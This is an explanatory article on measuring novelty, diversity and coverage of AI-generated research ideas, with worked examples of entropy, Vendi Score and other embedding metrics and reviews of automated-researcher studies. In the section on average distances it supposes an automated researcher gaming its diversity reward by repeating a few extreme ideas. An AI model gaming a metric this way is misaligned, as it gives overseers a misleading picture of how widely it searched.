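# Coverage and diversity metrics for AI-generated research ideas and agendas

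## What is being measured when ideas are called diverse or a field is called covered?

Coverage and diversity metrics measure how widely a collection of research ideas ranges. A research idea here is a question together with a method for answering it, usually a paragraph to a few pages long. Ecologists compute similar metrics for species and economists for firms, and much of the arithmetic comes from ecology. These metrics are now applied to research ideas because AI systems propose thousands of ideas and, in some cases, choose which to pursue.

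An automated researcher is an AI agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine and a code runner) that proposes ideas and may also test them and write up the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which does all of this and then reviews its own paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Other groups run many agents at once. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, and the agents wrote 936 studies. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms of coding agents a statement of scope but no scientific ideas, and they estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months.

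When agents produce more than people can read, nobody can tell by reading which directions the agents never tried. Two studies give reason to expect gaps. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel on one training problem at the AI company Anthropic, and agents that chose their own starting points soon crowded into a few approaches. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. For sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique already in the literature. The best methods did reduce sycophancy, but a leaderboard of near-identical methods gives almost no information about the remedies the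 agents passed over.

### Novelty, diversity and coverage

Novelty is how far one idea lies from earlier work. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as departure from existing knowledge and separates it from value, since a new idea can be wrong or useless. Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, so a single idea cannot have it. Coverage is the share of a stated reference, such as a list of categories or a body of papers, that a set of ideas reaches. The reference is always a stand-in for the research space, which is every idea that researchers could pursue on a subject, because nobody has a full list of those ideas.

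The three can conflict. Suppose all published remedies for sycophancy fall into four kinds: new training examples, a new training objective, edits to the model's internal activations, and better prompts. Suppose also nobody has proposed an "opinion filter", a program that removes the user's opinion from a question before the model reads it.

| A set of four ideas | Novelty | Diversity | Coverage |
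|---|---|---|---|
| Four versions of the opinion filter | High | Low | 0 of 4 |
| One textbook remedy of each kind | Near zero | High | 4 of 4 |
| An opinion filter, a second model that argues the other side, a warning light for the user, a fine on the developer | High | High | 0 of 4 |

The four filters and the mixed bag in the bottom row have the same novelty and coverage scores, so only a diversity score distinguishes them. In the same way, AI-generated ideas can each be rated highly novel and still repeat each other as a set. The textbook remedies score highest on coverage, even though none of them is new.

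Coverage and diversity also respond differently to volume. Adding an idea to a pool can raise coverage or leave it unchanged, but adding a near-copy lowers the average difference between ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, relies on this contrast. It measures the distance from each of 200 human ideas to the closest AI idea, in pools that grow from 100 AI ideas to 1,000. A pool covers the human ideas well if each one has an AI idea close to it, even if the rest of the pool is repetitive.

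Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured diversity, novelty and coverage separately on 219,655 AI-generated ideas. They measured diversity as "exploration breadth", the average distance between ideas in the same research area. Their "exploration distance" is the distance from each idea to the average position of the five papers that the agent started from. It measures novelty only relative to those five papers, so an idea can be far from them and still repeat a sixth. For coverage, they took the most frequent tenth of the keywords in the following year's human papers and computed the share that appeared in the AI ideas.

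### How two texts can be a distance apart

Most of these measurements need a number for how different two texts are. They usually get it by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular embedding model, gives every text 384 numbers. These numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 384 dimensions, although a person couldn't readily say what any single dimension means.

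Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (unrelated directions) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every arrow has length 1, the bottom is 1 and the similarity equals the top. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

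In a two-dimensional example, ideas A, B and C have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of A and B is their dot product, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and their distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. B and C have similarity 0.6 and distance 0.4, while A and C have similarity 0 and distance 1. By this measure, B is closely related to A and less closely to C, and A and C are unrelated.

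Embedding-based diversity scores treat ideas as similar or different according to whatever features the embedding model captures. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) re-encoded texts on different Wikipedia topics with a model sensitive to writing style, and the diversity scores no longer followed the differences in topic. Anyone who wants to know whether ideas differ in method should therefore check that the embedding captures method.

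### Variety, balance and disparity

Even when the distances between ideas are measured well, "more diverse" can mean several things. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared how ecologists, economists and others use the word and found three components. Variety is the number of categories present. Balance is how evenly the items are spread across them. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Stirling argues that each component is necessary for diversity but none is sufficient.

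Stirling's examples show that neither variety nor disparity alone is enough to measure diversity. Twenty kinds of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, although the beetle community has more variety. An electricity supply that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

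Disparity also matters before counting starts, because someone has to decide which differences are large enough to separate two categories. "Renewable energy" can be one category or half a dozen (wind, solar, hydro and so on), depending on who draws up the list. "Changing the training data" can likewise be one category of AI research or several.

### Entropy and the effective number

Once the categories exist, Shannon entropy sums up variety and balance in one figure. If pᵢ is the share of ideas in category i, the entropy in bits is

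H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), explains Shannon entropy as the smallest number of yes/no questions needed, on average, to identify the category of a randomly drawn item. With four categories of equal size, the answer is two, because the first question narrows the four categories to two and the second narrows those to one.

Entropy is an awkward scale for comparisons. Eight equally common species have an entropy of 3 bits and sixteen have 4, yet most people would call the second community twice as diverse. Jost's remedy is to convert entropy into an effective number, the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy:

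effective number = 2^H

Sixteen equally common species then count as 16, and eight as 8.

If 12 research ideas are split evenly among four topics, each topic's share is 1/4 and the Shannon entropy is H = 4 × (1/4 × 2) = 2 bits, for an effective number of 2² = 4 topics. If nine of the ideas are on one topic and one is on each of the others, the crowded topic contributes 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.311 bits and each of the other three contributes 0.083 × 3.585 = 0.299 bits, so H falls to 1.21 bits.

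| Ideas per topic | Topics reached | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 of 4 | 2.00 bits | 4.00 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.21 bits | 2.31 |

The lopsided set includes every topic, but by the entropy measure it is only as diverse as an evenly spread set of a little over two topics. How much to penalize the unevenness is a choice. Jost gives a family of effective numbers with a parameter q that sets how much weight common categories get. At q = 0, rare and common categories count equally, and the lopsided set scores 4. At q = 1, the entropy version, it scores 2.31. At q = 2, where the formula becomes 1/Σpᵢ², it scores 1.71. The evenly spread set scores 4 at every value of q.

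Effective numbers appear in work on AI-generated ideas, though not always under that name. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that 300 combinations of research concepts sampled independently by Anthropic's Claude model amounted to only 56.5 effective distinct ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) uses "coverage" to mean a normalised score over seven research paradigms. Training raised that score from 0.738 to 0.943, which the paper translates into about 1.4 additional effective categories. This score measures how evenly ideas are spread across the paradigms, so it is closer to diversity than to coverage. A model that produced one idea in each of the seven paradigms and then a hundred more in one of them would have full coverage in the ordinary sense but a very low effective number.

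Neither entropy nor the effective number in this form takes any notice of disparity. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the standard ecological indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. Stirling's formula brings the distances back in:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over every pair of different categories

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between categories i and j. For the 12 ideas, suppose first that the four topics are all at distance 1 from each other. The even spread scores 0.375 and the lopsided one 0.208. If the topics are near neighbours instead, at distance 0.2, the even spread drops to 0.075. An even spread over four closely related topics thus comes out below a lopsided spread over four distant ones, while entropy ranks them the other way round.

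Leinster and Cobbold build similarity into the effective number. At q = 2, their version is 1 divided by the expected similarity of two ideas drawn at random with replacement. Four topics with equal numbers of ideas and a similarity of 0.8 to each other then count as 1.18 topics. This is a large reduction, but it is appropriate when the four topics cover nearly the same work.

### What has to be settled before any calculation

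All of these formulas take a list of ideas as given, but automated researchers revise their ideas, which makes it hard to decide what counts as a separate item. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote a short paper for every method they tried, often an extension of an earlier one, and the total of 1,601 methods counts each paper separately. Someone interested in research agendas, the longer-lived directions that group many ideas under a shared aim and approach, might count only a handful in the same set. *EvoGens* (2026) measures diversity as the proportion of semantically unique ideas, which requires a cut-off for when two ideas are the same. Sorting ideas into categories raises the same problem. Jost points out that splitting every category into two equal halves exactly doubles the effective number of categories, so a finer list of topics can make the same ideas look twice as diverse.

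The measurement also depends on which text is embedded. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) joins all the parts of an idea into one text and embeds that. *MindFlow* (2026) embeds the motivation and the method separately, scores each, and averages the two scores. Separate scores can show that a set of ideas addresses one problem in different ways, or applies one method to different problems. Averaging can hide this distinction, since distances of 0 for motivation and 0.6 for method give 0.3, and so do 0.6 and 0. The method score matters more to someone who wants to know which approaches a team of agents has neglected, but when the parts are embedded together, a long shared description of the problem can obscure differences in method.

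The last decision is what to compare the ideas with. To measure novelty, Tang and Yang used five starting papers, while *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) has a language model judge each idea against the ten most relevant papers found by a search. An idea could count as novel under the first method but not the second. Diversity scores also need a reference point. Wen and colleagues sorted ideas into eleven method families, including "other", so the entropy can be at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. A score of two bits would be the maximum with four families but only middling with eleven. Tang and Yang's AI-generated ideas had an average distance of 0.554 from one another, which is hard to interpret without knowing that human papers from the same areas scored 0.599.

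## How is diversity computed from text embeddings?

The most popular diversity score is the average distance between text embeddings, which Tang and Yang used. Researchers compute more than twenty other scores from the same embeddings, and two scores can rank the same two sets of texts in opposite orders by diversity.

Two invented sets of 100 ideas show how this happens. Set A has 50 copies each of two unrelated ideas. Set B has 70 copies of one idea and 30 other ideas that are unrelated to it and to one another. Copies are at distance 0 (similarity 1), and unrelated ideas are at distance 1 (similarity 0). Set A could come from a team of agents that split evenly between two methods, and set B from a team that mostly used one method but tried 30 others once each.

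### Average distances

Mean pairwise distance is the average cosine distance over all pairs of ideas:

MPD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over every pair i < j

Mean pairwise distance can be almost equal for two sets with very different numbers of distinct ideas. Suppose the distance is 0 between copies of an idea and 1 between unrelated ideas. Set A has 50 copies of each of two unrelated ideas. Set B has 70 copies of one idea and 30 other ideas, all unrelated to it and to each other. Each set has 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. In set A, 2,500 pairs join unrelated ideas, so the mean distance is 2,500/4,950 = 0.505. In set B, 2,535 pairs do, so the mean is 0.512, although set B has 31 distinct ideas and set A has two.

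Ecologists use Rao's quadratic entropy (Q), the expected distance between two items drawn at random with replacement. It is twice Stirling's sum because it counts every pair in both orders. If every idea has weight 1/n, Q equals the mean pairwise distance times (n − 1)/n, because the same idea can be drawn twice, at a distance of 0. Q is 0.500 for set A and 0.507 for set B. Leinster and Cobbold's effective number at q = 2 is 1/(1 − Q), which is 2.00 for A and 2.03 for B. The effective number is easier to interpret than the average distance, but it doesn't help to separate the two sets.

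Average distance also levels off as variety grows. With m equally common, unrelated ideas, Q is 1 − 1/m, so doubling the number of ideas from 2 to 4 raises Q from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling it from 20 to 40 raises Q only from 0.95 to 0.975.

Average distance is also a poor target for optimization. In *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed 16 points in a unit square. The average distance was highest, at 0.91, with four points at each corner, while points spread over the whole square scored 0.71. An automated researcher rewarded for average distance could therefore score well by repeating a few extreme ideas.

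One advantage of mean pairwise distance is that its expected value is the same for small and large random samples. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* used it on groups of five ideas that a model wrote from the same eight papers, and on pools of 50 ideas written from different sets of papers. The effect of giving the model papers depended on which ideas were grouped together. Compared with giving it no papers, all five methods of choosing papers lowered diversity within the groups, by 5.6% to 17.9%, but four of the five raised diversity in the pools, by 10.2% to 18.1%.

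Another common score is the mean distance to the centroid, which is the average of all the embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, the mean cosine distance to the centroid equals 1 − √(1 − Q), so it adds no information to the average pairwise distance. Sets A and B score 0.293 and 0.298.

Some researchers take the 90th percentile of these distances instead of the mean. Set A still scores 0.293, since all its ideas are equally far from the centroid, but set B rises to 0.986, because the 90th percentile falls among the single ideas. If set B had 95 copies and only five single ideas, the 90th percentile would fall among the copies and the score would be almost zero. A third version uses the mean distance to the medoid, the actual idea that is closest on average to all the others. It gives 0.50 for set A and 0.30 for set B, which reverses the order and puts set A first.

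### Nearest neighbours and near-duplicates

A different approach is to ask how close each idea is to its nearest neighbour in the set, and average the answers:

NN = (1/n) Σ min dᵢⱼ, where the minimum is over all j other than i

Every idea in set A has an exact copy, so the score is 0. In set B, the 70 copies contribute 0 and the 30 single ideas contribute 1 each, for a score of 0.30. This measure detects repetition well but ignores everything beyond the closest match. A set of 50 unrelated ideas with two copies of each would also score 0, like set A. Using the distance to the second-nearest neighbour would fix that case but fail on ideas that come in threes.

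Counting the ideas left after removing near-duplicates measures diversity more directly. The usual procedure goes through the ideas in order and keeps each one unless its similarity to an idea already kept exceeds a threshold. This leaves two ideas in set A and 31 in set B. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* uses the share of unique ideas as its diversity score, which would be 2% for set A and 31% for set B.

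The count can depend on the order of the list. Suppose the similarity threshold is 0.5, and the similarity is 0.8 between ideas X and Y, 0.6 between Y and Z, and 0 between X and Z. Starting from X, the procedure keeps X, drops Y and keeps Z, for a count of two. Starting from Y, it drops both X and Z, for a count of one. The #Circles measure avoids this by finding the largest group of ideas in which every pair is farther apart than the threshold, but Mironov and Prokhorenkova note that computing it exactly is impractical for large sets.

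A count of distinct ideas also doesn't measure balance, or how evenly the copies are distributed among the ideas. Set B would still score 31 if its copies were spread evenly over all 31 ideas, although the team's effort would be divided very differently.

### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that works like the effective number of categories but needs no list of categories. The calculation has four steps:

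1. Make a matrix K with one row and one column per idea, and fill it with the similarities between ideas. The diagonal entries are 1, since every idea is identical to itself.
2. Divide every entry by n, the number of ideas.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result.
4. Take the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues, with natural logarithms, and raise e to that power.

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If K contains cosine similarities, each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of category shares in the entropy formula.

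Set A has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and 98 of zero. Its entropy is 0.693, and exp(0.693) = 2. Set B has one eigenvalue of 0.7, which contributes 0.250 to the entropy, and thirty of 0.01, which together contribute 1.382. Its entropy is therefore 1.631 after rounding, and exp(1.631) = 5.11. In both sets, each nonzero eigenvalue equals one group's share of the ideas. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, proved that this always holds when ideas are identical within groups and unrelated across them. In that case, the Vendi Score equals the effective number calculated by first sorting the ideas into groups.

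The score becomes more useful when ideas are partly similar. Friedman and Dieng's example with shapes and colours also works for problems and methods. In this version, 100 ideas cover two problems and two methods in equal numbers, and sharing a problem or a method each adds 0.5 to the similarity of two ideas. If each problem is always paired with its own method, there are two kinds of idea and the Vendi Score is 2. If all four combinations are equally common, the score rises to 2.83. Rao's quadratic entropy, which averages distances, is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the wider range of combinations in the second set.

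The Vendi Score can fall when an idea is added. Ideas X and Z from the threshold example are unrelated and have a score of 2. Adding Y, which is partly similar to both, changes the eigenvalues to 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and lowers the score to 1.89. Y's embedding is a blend of X's and Z's and adds no new direction, but a researcher might consider a combination of two methods a new idea. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found a related case in which moving one of three points away from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916.

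One study proposed three requirements for any diversity measure. Increasing the distance between two items should raise the score, adding a new item should give a higher score than adding a duplicate, and small changes in distance should cause only small changes in the score. None of the 14 existing measures it examined meets all three. The study constructed two that do, but both are too slow for large sets. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since proved that another measure meets the requirements when the distances are Euclidean.

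Pasarkar and Dieng extended the Vendi Score with the same parameter q that Jost uses to set the weight of common categories. Set A scores 2 whatever the value of q, but set B's score depends heavily on it:

| Order q | Vendi Score of set A | Vendi Score of set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 1 (the original score) | 2 | 5.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| Infinite | 2 | 1.43 |

At q = 0 the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and at infinite q it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. For image generators, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend q between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite q to detect duplication. A low q may also suit a search for neglected research directions, because those directions are rare.

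### Effective rank and participation ratio

The rank of a matrix of embeddings is the number of independent directions the embeddings span, which is 2 for set A and 31 for set B. Rank is nearly useless for real texts because any small difference in wording adds a direction. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli replaced the whole-number rank with a continuous one, the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalised singular values. Friedman and Dieng point out that the Vendi Score is the effective rank of the similarity matrix.

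However, effective rank depends heavily on which matrix is used. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes that one can start from the singular values of either a rectangular matrix or its square. For text, the rectangular matrix is the list of embeddings, and its singular values are proportional to the square roots of the Vendi eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes small values relatively larger, so Set B's effective rank is 5.1 from the similarity matrix but 24.1 from the embeddings. Two papers could therefore report very different effective ranks for the same ideas.

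The participation ratio uses squares instead of logarithms:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

When the eigenvalues add up to 1, this is the Vendi Score at q = 2, so the two sets score 2.00 and 2.03. *BenchScope* (2026) uses the ratio to count independent signals in AI benchmarks and explains that it is never larger than the entropy-based effective rank and responds more to dominant components. The 30 single ideas in set B therefore add almost nothing to its score.

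Many researchers centre the embeddings by subtracting their average before calculating the ratio. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) does this for recipes, then measures how evenly the remaining variation is spread over directions. After centring, Set A's two groups lie on a single line through the origin, so its ratio drops to 1. Set B's rises to 5.14 because subtracting the average removes much of the crowded idea's weight. Readers therefore need to know whether a paper centred its embeddings to interpret its participation ratio.

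| Score | Set A | Set B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.505 | 0.512 | Whether the distance comes from many rare ideas or a few large groups |
| 90th-percentile distance to the centroid | 0.293 | 0.986 | Outliers that make up less than a tenth of the set |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.30 | Everything beyond the closest match |
| Count of distinct ideas | 2 | 31 | Balance, and distances beyond the threshold |
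| Vendi Score (q = 1) | 2.00 | 5.11 | The novelty of combining existing directions |
| Participation ratio, not centred | 2.00 | 2.03 | Most of the contribution of rare ideas |
| Participation ratio, centred | 1.00 | 5.14 | The average position of the set |

### EmbDivBench: 21 measures on the same data

Invented sets can show how measures differ but not which ones work on real text. Su and colleagues built a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test this. They collected 21 embedding-based measures and sorted them into four families:

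- Distance-based measures, such as mean pairwise distance, summarize the distances directly.
- Geometry-based measures describe the shape or spread of the cloud of embeddings.
- Distribution-based measures, such as the Vendi Score, mostly use entropy or an effective number.
- Graph-based measures treat the texts as points in a network, with distances as the lengths of the links.

The benchmark changes one of Stirling's three components at a time. For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50. For balance, the distribution over 50 categories ranges from even to one in which a single category holds half of the items. For disparity, the 50 categories go from being clustered in 10 broader groups to being in 50 separate ones. Each test has five levels of 10,000 items each, and Su and colleagues ran it with five random seeds. A measure's score is the rank correlation between its values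 and the true order of the levels, so a score of 1 means all five were in the right order.

The tests used simulated points with 384 dimensions and sentences from Wikipedia, where the categories were topics such as anthropology and the broader groups were domains such as the humanities. On the simulated points, six measures, including mean pairwise distance, averaged at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation between seeds. No measure reached that standard on the Wikipedia sentences. The score for mean pairwise distance fell to roughly half its simulated level, and the disparity score for the log-determinant, which measures the volume the embeddings span, fell from 1.00 to 0.24.

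The best measure in each family did much better on the Wikipedia sentences:

| Measure | Family | Mean correlation over the three components |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | Graph | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia (squared distances from cluster centres) | Geometry | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance (mean nearest-neighbour distance) | Distance | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | Distribution | 0.77 |

Graph Entropy, the Vendi Score and Rényi Kernel Entropy (the logarithm of the uncentred participation ratio) all beat mean pairwise distance on variety, balance and disparity, with both kinds of data. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. On 10,000 embeddings, the Vendi Score also took about 3% as long to compute as mean pairwise distance, because its eigenvalues can come from a matrix with one row and column per embedding dimension.

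Graph Entropy, the overall winner, starts by turning each idea's distances to the others into shares that add up to 1. It then takes the entropy of those shares and adds up the results for all ideas:

fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ

GE = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ

An idea contributes most when it is equally far from all the others, and less when it has many close neighbours. In set A, each idea has 50 others at distance 1, so it contributes ln 50 = 3.91, and the total is 391.2. In set B, each of the 70 copies has only 30 others at distance 1 and contributes 3.40, while each unduplicated idea has 99 and contributes 4.60, for a total of 375.9.

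So the measure with the best overall record ranks set A above set B, while the Vendi Score and the count of distinct ideas rank B above A. This fits Su and colleagues' advice for each component. They recommend Graph Entropy for balance, and set A is perfectly balanced. For variety, they recommend Chamfer Distance or MST Dispersion, which is the total length of the shortest network of links connecting all the ideas. MST Dispersion is 1 for set A and 30 for set B. Someone looking for untried research directions cares mainly about variety and disparity, so the measure with the best overall record may be the wrong choice for them.

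Another weakness of Graph Entropy is that it uses shares of distance, so shrinking every distance to a tenth leaves the score unchanged. A hundred slight variations on one method, all equally far apart, would score as highly as a hundred unrelated methods.

The scores can also be hard to read. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, a software tool that computes 22 measures, tested three of them on 1,000 lines of text drawn from one to four sources:

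| Sources | Vendi Score | Graph Entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 6,898.4 | 0.812 |
| News and scientific abstracts | 137.6 | 6,897.5 | 0.917 |
| The same plus GitHub | 178.8 | 6,900.9 | 0.941 |
| The same plus YouTube | 202.7 | 6,902.2 | 0.952 |

The Vendi Score more than doubled. Mean pairwise distance also rose, three quarters of it when the first source was added. Graph Entropy changed by less than 0.1% and fell slightly at that first step.

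EmbDivBench has limits as a guide to research ideas. Its texts are sentences of 100 to 300 characters, whereas an idea can run to several pages. About 18% of the sentences that one author checked didn't match their assigned topic, but the rate was similar across levels, so it shouldn't have changed the order much. Disparity was the hardest component on both kinds of data, and its results depended on the embedding model. Graph Entropy scored 0.80 on disparity with MiniLM but only 0.50 with Qwen3, a larger model, and MST Dispersion did better on average across three models. No measure responded to one component alone, so a rise in any single score can't show whether a system found more approaches, spread its effort more evenly or moved into more distant areas.

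### How the embedding model, text length, set size and threshold affect the score

Embedding models differ in how similar they make unrelated texts look. *HindSight* (2026), which matches AI-generated ideas to papers, used SPECTER2, a model trained on citations between papers. Among texts on AI and machine learning, nearly all similarities were between 0.91 and 0.98.

Compression like this sharply lowers the Vendi Score. Suppose 100 ideas are all equally different from one another. If the embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.3, the Vendi Score is about 45; at 0.94, it is about 1.6. Scores from different embedding models are therefore not comparable, even for the same ideas.

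Rankings can be much more stable across embedding models. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared methods of generating scientific ideas by their Vendi Scores and repeated the comparison with five embedding models. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the main model, and the same method came first every time. Mean pairwise distance was less consistent on EmbDivBench. It was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonable on both with Qwen3, and strong only on balance with E5.

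The gap in diversity between two sets can also look small with an embedding model that captures meaning and large with one that captures style. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. The Vendi Scores for meaning were 89.0 for people and 83.8 for language models, while those for style were 3.3 for people and 1.57 for language models. Shared vocabulary raises similarity even with an embedding model meant to capture meaning. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both mention sensors, tracking and an app.

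Differences in wording can also inflate the scores. If the copies in sets A and B are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1, the Vendi Score doubles from 2 to 4.0 for set A and rises from 5.1 to 8.6 for set B, although neither set contains any new ideas. Mean pairwise distance rises by only about a tenth, to 0.555 for set A and 0.561 for set B. A system that rewords its ideas more freely could therefore look more inventive than it is.

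Text length can affect embeddings in two ways. Most embedding models cut off text beyond a maximum length, so the embedding of a long proposal that opens with its motivation may leave out its method. The emb-diversity tool can split long texts into chunks, embed each chunk and combine the results. Length itself can also change a text's embedding. To control for this, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) cut the messages of interacting language models into blocks with the same number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), then drew 200 samples from the early part of each run and 200 from the late part. The normalised Vendi Score fell from 0.716 to 0.696, a difference so small that an uncontrolled change in message length could hide or imitate it.

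Most scores other than mean pairwise distance depend on set size. Ten ideas can have a Vendi Score of at most 10, however original they are, so comparing them directly with a set of 100 is unfair. Graph Entropy is a sum over ideas and grows even faster, from 460 for 100 unrelated ideas to 1,059 for 200. The usual remedy is to compare random subsets of equal size. The recipe study, for example, averaged over 50 random subsets of 168 recipes from each AI-generated collection.

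A threshold for near-duplicates only makes sense for a particular embedding model. *HindSight* had to set its threshold for matching ideas to papers at 0.96, since at 0.8 practically every text would have matched. With the paraphrased versions of sets A and B, any threshold between 0 and 0.9 gives the right counts of 2 and 31, but 0.95 gives 100 for both. Real similarities rarely leave such a wide gap between paraphrases and new ideas, so it's worth reporting the count at several thresholds and reading some of the pairs just above and below each one.

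## Why can AI ideas be rated novel one at a time yet be less diverse together?

Reviewers rate the novelty of each idea separately, so an AI system's ideas can be rated novel even if the system often repeats itself. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write research ideas or to review them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas, but about 95% of the ideas the AI system generated were near-duplicates of earlier ones.

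### How the experiment worked

All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. They covered seven topics, including social bias, factual accuracy and computer code. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea within ten days, for $300 and a chance of a $1,000 bonus. The AI system supplied one idea on the same topic for every human idea, so neither side could gain by choosing more exciting topics.

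The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in June 2024. For each topic it went through four steps:

1. Claude searched for up to 120 papers and scored them for relevance.
2. It wrote 4,000 short "seed ideas". About half the time the prompt included ten of the top papers, and it listed the titles of earlier ideas with a request not to repeat them.
3. A program removed the near-duplicates, and Claude expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals.
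4. Claude compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds and ranked them by the number of wins.

The top-ranked proposals formed one group of 49 AI ideas. The first author chose a second group of 49 by hand from the same pool, and 17 ideas were in both groups. A language model then rewrote the ideas in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

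Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by Claude | AI ideas chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The novelty gap of 0.80 points is a little under half a standard deviation. It stayed significant after averaging the scores for each idea, and in a comparison of the scores that the same reviewer gave to AI and human ideas. AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not significant. On the review form, a novelty score of 5 meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and 6 meant that the difference was probably enough. The average human idea scored just below 5, and the average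 AI idea scored between 5 and 6.

### The duplicate count

Si and colleagues embedded the seed ideas with MiniLM-L6-v2 and counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not duplicates. Non-duplicates became rarer as the run went on and their total levelled off, but estimating how many ideas remained unseen takes further statistics.

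This rule is stricter than the usual procedure, which compares each idea only with those already kept. In the threshold example, the usual procedure keeps X and Z, but this rule also drops Z because it resembles Y. A long chain of gradually changing ideas can therefore count as one, so the pool may have held more than 200 distinct ideas per topic. The seed ideas also shared a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, all of which tend to raise similarity.

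The count has no human baseline either, because no researcher wrote 4,000 ideas on one topic, and people who write one idea each can't repeat themselves. Evidence that AI ideas are less diverse than human ones has to come from studies that measured both. In Tang and Yang's study, for example, the AI ideas were closer together than the human papers.

### Why the two results are compatible

The average novelty of a set treats every idea separately:

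average novelty = (1/n) Σ ν(xᵢ)

where ν(xᵢ) is the rating of idea i against earlier work. Suppose the 4,000 seed ideas are 200 distinct ideas in 20 versions each, and all versions of an idea get the same rating. The average over the 4,000 is then the same as the average over the 200, and it would not change with 2,000 versions of each. Distances between ideas, which determine every diversity score, don't appear in the formula at all.

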